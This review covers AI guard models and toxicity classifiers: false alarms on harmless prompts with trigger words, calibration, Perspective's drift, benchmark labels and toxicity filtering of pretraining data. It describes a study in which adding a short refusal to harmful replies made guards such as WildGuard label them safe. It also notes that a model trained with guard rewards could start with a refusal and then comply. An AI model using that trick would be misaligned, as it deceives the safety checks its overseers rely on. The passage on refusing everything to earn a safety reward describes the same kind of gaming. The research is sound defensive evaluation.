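Only the training data changed between versions, so the differences in results must come mainly from the data. The gap between the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix versions may partly reflect a difference in threshold, because the Aegis version flagged more harmless and more unsafe prompts. A threshold difference cannot explain the results of the ToxicChat version, which flagged more harmless prompts than the WildGuardMix version but fewer unsafe ones.

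A good XSTest score doesn't guarantee good results on similar prompts. Lek and colleagues also tested guards on PHTest, another collection of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard | F1 on XSTest | PHTest prompts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 94.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 90.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.4 | 5.2 |
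| NemoGuard 8B | 86.7 | 19.7 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 85.5 | 26.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 41.2 | 2.0 |

WildGuard had the highest XSTest score of the guards tested, but it flagged almost a quarter of PHTest's harmless prompts. ShieldGemma 27B rarely flagged them, but it flagged few prompts of any kind, and its F1 on ToxicChat was only 30.

NotInject varies the number of cues. Its prompts are harmless but contain trigger words, which are words typical of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into a model's input to override its original ones. It has 113 prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Granite Guardian, a guard from IBM, flagged 2 of the prompts with one trigger word (1.77%), 6 with two and 12 with three (10.62%), as we would expect if each extra cue raised the score. ShieldGemma flagged none. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, NemoGuard and Llama Guard 3 and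 4 each flagged between one and four of the prompts with three trigger words, which is too few to rank them.

Ordinary text can trigger a guard model. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) examined some of their own small guard's errors. It had flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. In other cases the benchmark's label looked wrong, such as a "safe" label on a request for a hit man. These examples don't show how common each kind of error is.

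### Harmful text that looks safe

GLiGuard also missed harmful requests inside long stories or role-play. Zaratiana and colleagues suspect that the story's length and detail dilute the signs of harm. The older detectors had similar trouble with hate that contains no slurs.

A refusal can be a misleading sign that a chatbot's reply is safe. Developers building training data for guards often get safe replies to harmful requests from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful replies from models without that training. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, suspected that guards learn from such data to treat refusal language as proof that a reply is harmless. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training set for the guard GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful.

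The experiment tested nine guard models from six families by adding a short refusal to harmful replies and leaving the rest of each reply unchanged. In the control, the added sentences contained no refusal. For each of the five guards with known training data, the table shows the percentage of the 282 harmful replies in WildGuardTest that the guard originally flagged but stopped flagging when at least one of three sentences was added.

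| Guard | Training data | Refusals | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard had initially caught only 67% of the harmful replies, so the refusals made it miss more than half of the ones it had caught. The other four models, versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, had rates from 6% to 18%. Their developers have not disclosed the mix of their training data. Smaller versions of a guard were usually more sensitive than larger ones.

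The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data reacted barely more to refusals than to the control sentences. That dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which explain the danger or offer other help instead of just refusing. These replies probably weakened the link the guards learned between refusals and safety, but the guards Feng and colleagues compared also differ in their underlying models. Training one guard with and without the extra replies would be a firmer test.

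Aegis 2.0 also led to the most false alarms on XSTest, while WildGuardMix led to the fewest. A dataset can therefore make a guard model less reliant on one surface cue but more reliant on another.

Feng and colleagues also found a way to repair a guard without retraining it. They identified the attention heads and neurons that carried the effect and switched them off, which removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of these components. Across seven guards, the average failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the average F1 on unaltered replies dropped by only 0.3 points. The search used examples from WildGuardMix, but the repair also lowered the failure rate on other datasets, from 20.4% to 4.1% on the Aegis 2.0 test set and from 17% to 4% on BeaverTails. However, these tests used the same refusal sentences as the search, so they are weaker evidence of how well the repair handles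 other wordings.

The user's prompt can also mislead a guard that is supposed to judge only the reply. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompts raised the share of replies flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and replies.

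### Can operators trust a guard's confidence?

A cascade, which sends only the uncertain cases to a stronger model, works poorly if the first filter is very confident when it is wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by their stated confidence and compares that confidence with how often they were right:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|.

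Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of predictions in group m, and N is the total. A guard that is 95% confident on every prompt and right on 80% of them has an ECE of 15%.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for nine guards on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge), and the guards tended to be overconfident. The error also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. On replies to jailbreaks, WildGuard's error ranged from 9.2% for Qwen to 37.3% for Koala.

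Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's replies have trouble with replies from other models. Llama Guard's training replies, for example, all came from Meta's models. This can't be the whole explanation, because WildGuard's training replies came from more diverse models and its error still varied fourfold.

They also tried temperature scaling, which divides a guard's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. They chose the constant on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks. The average error on prompts fell by about 2 points at most. On replies, it fell by up to 3 points for eight of the guards and rose by 3 for MD-Judge.

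Lek and colleagues' 2026 figures look better, but they don't show that guards have improved, because errors also differ between the two studies for the same guards on the same benchmark. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3's error was 14.5% in the 2024 study and 7.7% in the 2026 one, and WildGuard's was 19.8% and 8.0%. The two teams must have prepared the data or calculated the confidences differently. Averaged over seven test sets, the 2026 errors were 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard, 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 25.8% for Granite Guardian 2B.

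### Pairs of examples with the same vocabulary

If a word appears equally often in safe and unsafe training examples, it doesn't help predict the label. Developers can arrange this by writing examples in pairs that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two prompt guards from Astroware AI that rely heavily on such pairs. The developers divided their policy into thousands of narrow subcategories and had a language model write harmless counterparts for the harmful ones. Arson, for instance, is paired with fire investigation, which shares words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point". Both halves of a pair always go into the same split of the data, because a guard trained on one half could recognise the topic when tested on the other.

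The developers also applied role-play framings and text encodings to both harmful and harmless prompts. An early design translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty. The developers then translated harmless prompts as well.

The larger HaloGuard, with four billion parameters, had an average F1 of 92.1 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard. Its biggest leads over the best competitor were 9 points on ToxicChat and 7 on WildGuardTest, but its training data drew on prompts from ToxicChat's training set and from WildGuard, so neither benchmark tested it on a new source. The training data also included XSTest prompts, so XSTest is not an independent test.

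OpenAI's moderation set is a fairer test because it is not among the listed sources. The larger model led by 6 points on that set, and the smaller one by 3. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are not listed either, but they contain no safe prompts, so they can't be used to test whether the pairs reduced false alarms. The competing guards also differ from HaloGuard in many ways besides the pairs, so the 6-point lead doesn't measure how much the pairs contributed.

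Islam and Surdeanu tried to get more out of existing examples by labelling the words that made a prompt unsafe. For each prompt, they asked GPT-4o-mini why the prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe. They used GPT-4o-mini's word labels only if it rejected the question with the false premise. They then trained their model to predict the word labels together with whether the prompt was safe.

None of their models had trained on XSTest, and the results on it were mixed. In six comparisons with models that learned only the verdict, the false positive rate fell in four, stayed the same in one and rose slightly in one. In the comparison with the biggest drop, from 33.6% to 22.0%, the share of unsafe prompts caught also fell, from 86% to about 82%. The largest model trained on WildGuardMix had the best result. It wrongly flagged 4 of the 250 harmless prompts instead of 16, and caught slightly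 more of the unsafe ones.

### Scoring the text under each label

Lek and colleagues changed the training objective itself. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, compares how probable the text would be if it were unsafe with how probable it would be if it were safe. Its score is

s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe),

and it flags the text if s is above 0. When the text is a chatbot's reply, the context is the user's prompt, which appears in both terms. When the text is a prompt, there is no context apart from the label.

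The guard is built on LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next word. To estimate each term, the guard hides 15% of the tokens, measures how well the model predicts them under the term's label, and averages over three random selections. This takes six runs of the model, whereas an ordinary guard typically needs one.

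If half of all texts are unsafe, a text with score s has a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>) of being unsafe. The threshold of 0 assumes the same base rate. At ToxicChat's base rate of 7%, a text would need a score above about 2.6 to be more likely unsafe than safe.

The method should discourage shortcuts because the model has to account for the whole text, not just its most alarming phrase. But some incentive remains, since part of the training loss still rewards any difference between the two terms that gives the right verdict, and a phrase far more probable under "unsafe" can dominate that difference.

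LLaDA-Guard was trained on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, and its main tests all used other datasets. Its F1 averaged 84.9 across six of them, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8 and a little above Qwen3Guard 8B's 82.8. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, the lowest in the study but less than a percentage point below Llama Guard 3's.

The gains on misleading cues are clearer. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, about half of WildGuard's rate, and none of the 339 in NotInject. In the test that paired safe replies with unsafe prompts, the share of replies it flagged rose by only 6 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged fewer PHTest prompts, 5%, but its average F1 on the six mixed datasets was only 78.

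To find out how much of this came from the scoring method, Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the verdict directly. F1 was up to 2 points lower on three sets of prompts and about 8 points lower on two sets of replies. This comparison favours the new method, because the model had been trained to score texts, not to predict verdicts. A fairer comparison would use a second copy of LLaDA trained to predict verdicts from the same 40,000 examples.

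## Does detoxification improve the text or only the classifier's score?

Detoxification means changing a language model so that it produces less toxic text. Researchers usually test it by running a toxicity classifier on the model's output, and many detoxification methods also rely on a toxicity classifier. The score can therefore improve because the text is less harmful or because the classifier misses the kind of harm that remains. In the most detailed study of this problem, from 2021, people rated the detoxified text as less toxic, but the scores became a less reliable measure of the remaining toxicity.

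### Why a better score overstates the improvement

Suppose that a text's score is

S = T + E,

where T is its true harm and E is the classifier's error. Selecting texts with low scores picks out some that are harmless and some whose harm the classifier underestimates. If T and E are independent and normally distributed, a text that scores d points below average is on average only ρd points less harmful than average, where

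ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If harm has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, ρ is 0.8, so four-fifths of an improvement in the score is real. If detoxification then shrinks the variance of harm to 1 and the errors stay the same size, ρ falls to 0.5. A scorer can become less informative simply because detoxification has worked.

A real classifier's errors are worse than random noise because they follow patterns that training can pick up. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) collected examples of Perspective's errors in both directions. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.25 to "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" and 0.67 to a sentence calling it "freaking crazy" that someone had surfed a 40-foot wave. It also scored all 18 of their harmless examples with swear words as toxic.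 They wrote most of the examples to fool Perspective, so the results don't give error rates, but a developer who selected for low scores would keep the remark about girls and throw out the one about surfing.

### A benchmark built on Perspective

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, which became the standard test of detoxification. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. A language model then writes 25 new continuations for each prompt, and Perspective scores them. One measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The other, the probability of toxicity, is the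 share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

Perspective's scores therefore determined which sentences went into the test, which prompts counted as toxic and how well each model did. Looking at the worst of 25 continuations also magnifies the effect of false alarms. If Perspective wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, a model that writes nothing harmful will still have a probability of toxicity of 1 − 0.99<sup>25</sup>, or 22%.

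### DeepMind's comparison with human ratings

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three methods at DeepMind on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- A training filter removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, then the team trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
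- An output filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. It used a separate BERT classifier, so that Perspective wouldn't be both filter and grader.
- A steering method called PPLM used a probe to predict toxicity from the model's activations, then shifted the activations to make toxic text less likely.

These training filters were very strict. Only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher, and Welbl and colleagues note that a sensible threshold for moderating comments would be 0.7 to 0.9.

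For the human ratings, they prepared 300 continuations from each version of the model. A random sample would have contained very few high scores, so they included more of them and corrected for this when averaging. At least three people rated each continuation in the context of its prompt, using Perspective's annotation instructions with slight changes. Agreement between raters was similar to that for the Wikipedia comments used to develop Perspective, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

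The first two columns of figures in the table give Perspective's estimate of the probability of toxicity, in percent. The last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the continuations in the same order.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 44 | 0.49 |
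| Training filter at 0.05 | 41 | 17 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 31 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Steering | 76 | 25 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 8 | 1 | 0.17 |
| All three | 8 | 1 | 0.49 |

Model versions with lower average Perspective scores generally also had lower average toxicity ratings from people, so detoxification improved the text as well as the score. In one test with tweets as prompts, the strictest training filter reduced average human-rated toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in White-aligned English, on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of these drops is uncertain because each group had only 100 continuations, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

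However, Perspective's high scores became much less reliable as detoxification got stronger. Among continuations that it scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives.

Some of the false positives are strange. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring continuations from a model with both the strictest training filter and the output filter. One describes a beer and scored 0.90, and another advertises double bass lessons and scored 0.95. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, and those letters probably raised their Perspective scores.

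Identity terms were another problem. Before filtering, 4.1% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". With the strictest training filter, 30.2% did. One of the researchers read 50 of these flagged continuations containing the word and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

The base-rate effect again explains some of this decline. If Perspective flags 80% of toxic continuations and 1% of harmless ones, cutting the toxic share from 10% to 0.5% lowers Perspective's precision from 90% to 29%. So a high share of false positives after detoxification doesn't show that the model has learned to exploit the classifier.

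The correlations fell with both kinds of filter but rose with steering. The correlation for all three methods combined is weak evidence because only three of the continuations had Perspective scores of 0.75 or higher. The correlation between BERT's scores and people's ratings was 0.59 for the original model and 0.62 after the output filter, even though that filter used BERT's scores to choose outputs.

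### The cost to marginalised groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predicted text about different groups. They used loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Lower loss means better prediction. The training filters raised loss on ordinary text, and raised it more on text about some groups.

The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with a loss of 3.41 for both. The model trained on filtered data was worse on the sentences about women. Before filtering, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but its loss rose the most after filtering. Filtering also worsened prediction of tweets in African-American English more than tweets in White-aligned English, although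 the unfiltered model was already worse at predicting African-American English. A filter that removes documents for mentioning a group also removes friendly and neutral text about that group, so the model has less to learn from.

Similar losses across groups don't prove that a filter is fair. Suppose an output filter lets flagged text through with a small probability ε. It can reduce the probability of a given document by a factor of ε at most, so for a document of n tokens, the loss per token rises by no more than

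−(ln ε) / n.

If ε is one in a hundred million and the document has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18, which is about how much the strictest training filter raised loss on the least toxic documents. A filter could therefore block almost every passage about female actors with only a small increase in loss. To detect this, researchers have to examine the text the filtered model writes.

### When the classifier changes

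Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling its users. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts and found that the number of prompts classified as toxic had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed. About 10,300 prompts had switched from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had switched from non-toxic to toxic. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still did. The lower scores may well have been more accurate, but they were not comparable with the old ones.

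This affected published rankings. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time, scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. When HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved output of all 37 models. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic text fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

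Research on detoxification had the same problem. A paper accepted only months earlier reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% for a method called UDDIA. The same output now scored 23.6%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a successful detoxification method. The UDDIA paper had copied the scores of older methods from previous work, a common shortcut that can make a change in the classifier look like an improvement from the new method. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods' outputs at the same time, UDDIA looked worse relative to the older methods than it had in the paper.

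Their main recommendation was to rescore all the text in a comparison at the same time. That will be impossible once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to study its behaviour but not to score new text. They also report that, because of an undocumented limit, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so a long reply could get a low score because its toxic part came later.

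### Perspective's labels in a 2026 benchmark

Perspective's scores still affect how guard models are rated. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* takes 67,521 of its 79,331 items from RealToxicityPrompts, including every safe item. For each of these, it averages Perspective's scores for the prompt and the continuation on seven attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity, and labels the item unsafe if the highest average is above 0.5. A guard model therefore loses points when it disagrees with Perspective, even if a person would agree with the guard model.

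The labels are also very sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would relabel more than half of the unsafe items from this source as safe (17,994 of 31,583). The benchmark appears to use the scores published in 2020, and by 2023 the prompts' average toxicity score had fallen by 0.10. The guards' ranking by recall stayed much the same across thresholds, but this is only limited reassurance because the scores came from Perspective at every threshold.

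The table compares the recall (%) of five of the 14 guards on these items with their recall on HarmBench and on BeaverTails, which people labelled.

| Guard | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| EthicalEye | 71 | 31 | 7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 67 | 93 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 22 | 63 | 92 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 | 36 | 81 |

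EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, beats WildGuard on the items that Perspective labelled but flags only 7 of the 103 HarmBench prompts. Agreement with Perspective therefore doesn't show that a classifier can recognise dangerous requests.

Overall, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard 25%, which the researchers describe as dangerously low. But if a guard flags only what its policy forbids, its measured recall is the share of items labelled unsafe that the policy forbids, multiplied by the share of those that the guard catches. A guard that caught everything its policy forbids would score 33% if the policy covered a third of the items labelled unsafe. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe items here, so a guard that caught none of those and all of the others would score 27%.

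This probably explains much of Llama Guard's result. Its policy follows MLCommons' hazard categories, which don't include swearing or ordinary insults. It caught 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment, compared with 81% of the violence. Its recall was about 64% on the items from the other three sources, so the overall figure of 33% greatly understates its recall on content its policy forbids. But it also caught only 33% of the hate speech, which its policy does forbid, so policy isn't the whole explanation unless many of those labels are wrong.

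The same argument is weaker for gpt-oss-safeguard, which had policies written for the benchmark's own categories, including profanity, and still caught only about 37% of the items from the other sources. Mismatched labels may account for some of the misses. The benchmark tests only prompts, but the RealToxicityPrompts labels also depend on the continuation, and BeaverTails was designed to judge answers to questions, so a guard could lose points for missing harm in text it wasn't given.

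### Guards as rewards and judges

Developers now use guard models in some of the roles Perspective used to have. Alibaba has used Qwen3Guard as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This selects for the guard's errors more strongly than filtering a fixed set of documents does, because the model can produce new kinds of text that the guard wrongly accepts.

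The easiest way to earn such a reward is to refuse everything, so Alibaba also tried a reward that penalised refusals and favoured helpful answers. It used other models, including WildGuard, to check the results. A second guard helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but WildGuard is a questionable choice because Feng and colleagues found that it often labelled a harmful reply safe when a refusal was added. A model trained to begin with a refusal and then comply could score well with both guards.

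Researchers also use guards and other language models as judges to decide whether an attack on a chatbot has produced a harmful reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold helped little. Combining the judges also helped little, because they often made the same mistakes.

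The judges did hardly better than chance on a filtered set of replies, which doesn't mean they would do as badly on chatbot replies in general. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should get right, and kept the false positives that had fooled the first judge. This is the selection problem again, since much of what separates the remaining replies is error. The result matters most to researchers who count an attack as successful as soon as one judge flags a reply.

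An attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts gives a judge up to 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm, much as RealToxicityPrompts gives Perspective 25. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision.

### What separate scorers and human checks fix

Using a fixed, public scorer solves the problem of silent updates. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, replaced Perspective with an open RoBERTa classifier partly for this reason. Their detoxification method, AURA, finds neurons that respond more strongly to toxic comments and turns them down. It multiplies each one's output by

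α = 1 − 2(A − 0.5),

where A is the chance that the neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random harmless one. A neuron with an A of 0.75 has its output halved, and one at 0.5 or below stays as it is.

According to the classifier, AURA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 across seven language models. Human raters found the detoxified text about half as toxic on average, so the improvement was real and roughly as large as the classifier's scores indicated. The classifier was separate from Perspective but fairly similar to it, and their Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.66. Suau and colleagues also used comments from Jigsaw to find the neurons AURA targets. The method failed against some prompts that told the model to be unethical or foolish, and they suspect this was because the comments didn't cover those ideas.

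A second classifier can expose errors that only the first makes. In Welbl and colleagues' study, with both the training and output filters in place, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.17 with human ratings, while BERT's had a correlation of 0.43. Checking the high-scoring continuations with BERT would probably have shown that many were false positives, though it would not have revealed harm that both classifiers missed.

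Human ratings can reveal those misses only if people also read text with low scores. Welbl and colleagues took 35% of their sample from the lowest quarter of Perspective's scale, which is why their finding that the text improved is convincing. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people read only flagged replies, so its correction removes false alarms but can't add the attacks the first judge missed.

Welbl and colleagues gave their raters Perspective's annotation instructions so that they could compare its scores directly with human ratings, but this meant the raters shared its definition of toxicity. The instructions left open whether sarcasm, discriminatory political opinions or quotations of toxic text should count as toxic. Annotating toxic text is both expensive and unpleasant, and 62% of the annotators said at some point that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic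 text.

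## What does filtering pretraining data with a classifier remove?

If an output filter blocks too much, its operator can change the threshold. Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are much harder to reverse because they affect what the model learns. To put a removed document back, the developer has to retrain the model or at least train it further.

### The word list behind C4

C4 is a widely used collection of English web pages from April 2019. Its developers removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, which had been compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list includes slurs but also the word "sex". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without this filter to see what the filter had removed.

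The word list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. That is 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were about three times as long as the others. A single listed word was enough to remove a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. Only 31% were in groups of mostly sexual pages, and other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned races or ethnicities. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" ones.

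The word list used to filter C4 removed 42% of the pages estimated to be in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These rates are rough because the model that estimated dialect was trained on tweets. The word list wasn't the main reason that C4 has so little African-American English. The dialect accounted for 0.07% of the remaining pages, and would have accounted for only about 0.11% without the word list.

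A word list uses nothing but surface cues, so these errors are not surprising. A trained classifier might make fewer of them.

### Toxicity filters and quality filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each to measure the effects of choices like this. For the toxicity filters, they scored a version of C4 made without the word-list step using Perspective, and removed the text that scored above a threshold. They fine-tuned each model to recognise offensive or hateful text and tested it on four datasets. They also measured how much toxic text each model generated, again using Perspective, and how well it answered questions on unrelated subjects.

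The table gives the average change in each result, in percent, compared with training on all the data.

| Filter | Data kept (%) | Recognising toxicity | Writing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective above 0.95 | 98 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Perspective above 0.9 | 95 | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Perspective above 0.7 | 86 | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Perspective above 0.5 | 76 | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
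| Perspective above 0.3 | 61 | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| C4's word list | 79 | −1.8 | −25.6 | not reported |
| Least toxic text removed | 92 | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |

Stricter filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing the least toxic text had the opposite effect on both.

Most of the losses in recognition are small enough that each could be noise. Longpre and colleagues give two sets of results for training on all of C4 that differ by 1.9 points on one recognition test. But recognition got steadily worse as the filter got stricter, both on C4 and on the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books and research papers.

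At the strictest threshold, the loss is also larger than average on the two adversarial datasets, which contain text meant to fool classifiers. Scores fell by 7 and 9 points on those datasets, but by only 1 or 2 points on two others. A base model trained on little toxic text may therefore make a worse guard model, especially on difficult cases.

Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic writing nearly as much as the word list did, while removing 14% of the data instead of 21%. However, Perspective also scored the output, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

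The same threshold can remove very different shares of the data in different studies. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their data at a threshold of 0.5, whereas only 0.6% of Welbl and colleagues' documents scored that high. The two teams used different versions of the data and probably different versions of Perspective.

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, which is more common than a toxicity filter. They used Google's classifier for PaLM, which had learned to recognize text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated text improved question answering by 0.7% to 2.5%, even when the filter discarded more than half of the data. This suggests that toxicity filters hurt question answering partly because of what they remove, not only because they leave less data.

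But the quality filter also raised toxic writing by 7% to 11%. Part of the reason may be that books rank high on both quality and toxicity, since novels contain swearing and sex. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic writing, by about 10%. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the increase is only 3% to 6% if we use the other set of results for the full C4 as the baseline.

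### Adding 4chan to the training data

If a model needs toxic examples to recognise toxicity, it might also need them to learn to avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training each version twice.

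Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data increased, while general knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. All of these models were weak, since random guessing would score 25%.

Li and colleagues think that rare concepts get tangled up with others inside a model. If a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, the entanglement of concept i is

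E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|,

where v<sub>i</sub> is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction. A value near 1 means that pushing the model away from concept i would also disturb another concept. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as it became more common in training. For OLMo-1B they tested this less directly, by training probes to detect toxicity. The probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text.

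They then tried to detoxify the models. One method was prompting the models for respectful text. Another was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. A third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour the better of two replies. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%. Perspective scored the toxicity from 0 to 100, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

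| Method | ToxiGen: no 4chan | ToxiGen: 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% | Loss: no 4chan | Loss: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
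| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the C4 model but ended up less toxic with every method. However, steering also damaged its general predictions more, so it is fairer to compare the two models at a similar loss than at the same steering strength. Strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model both give a loss of almost 2.9. At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3).

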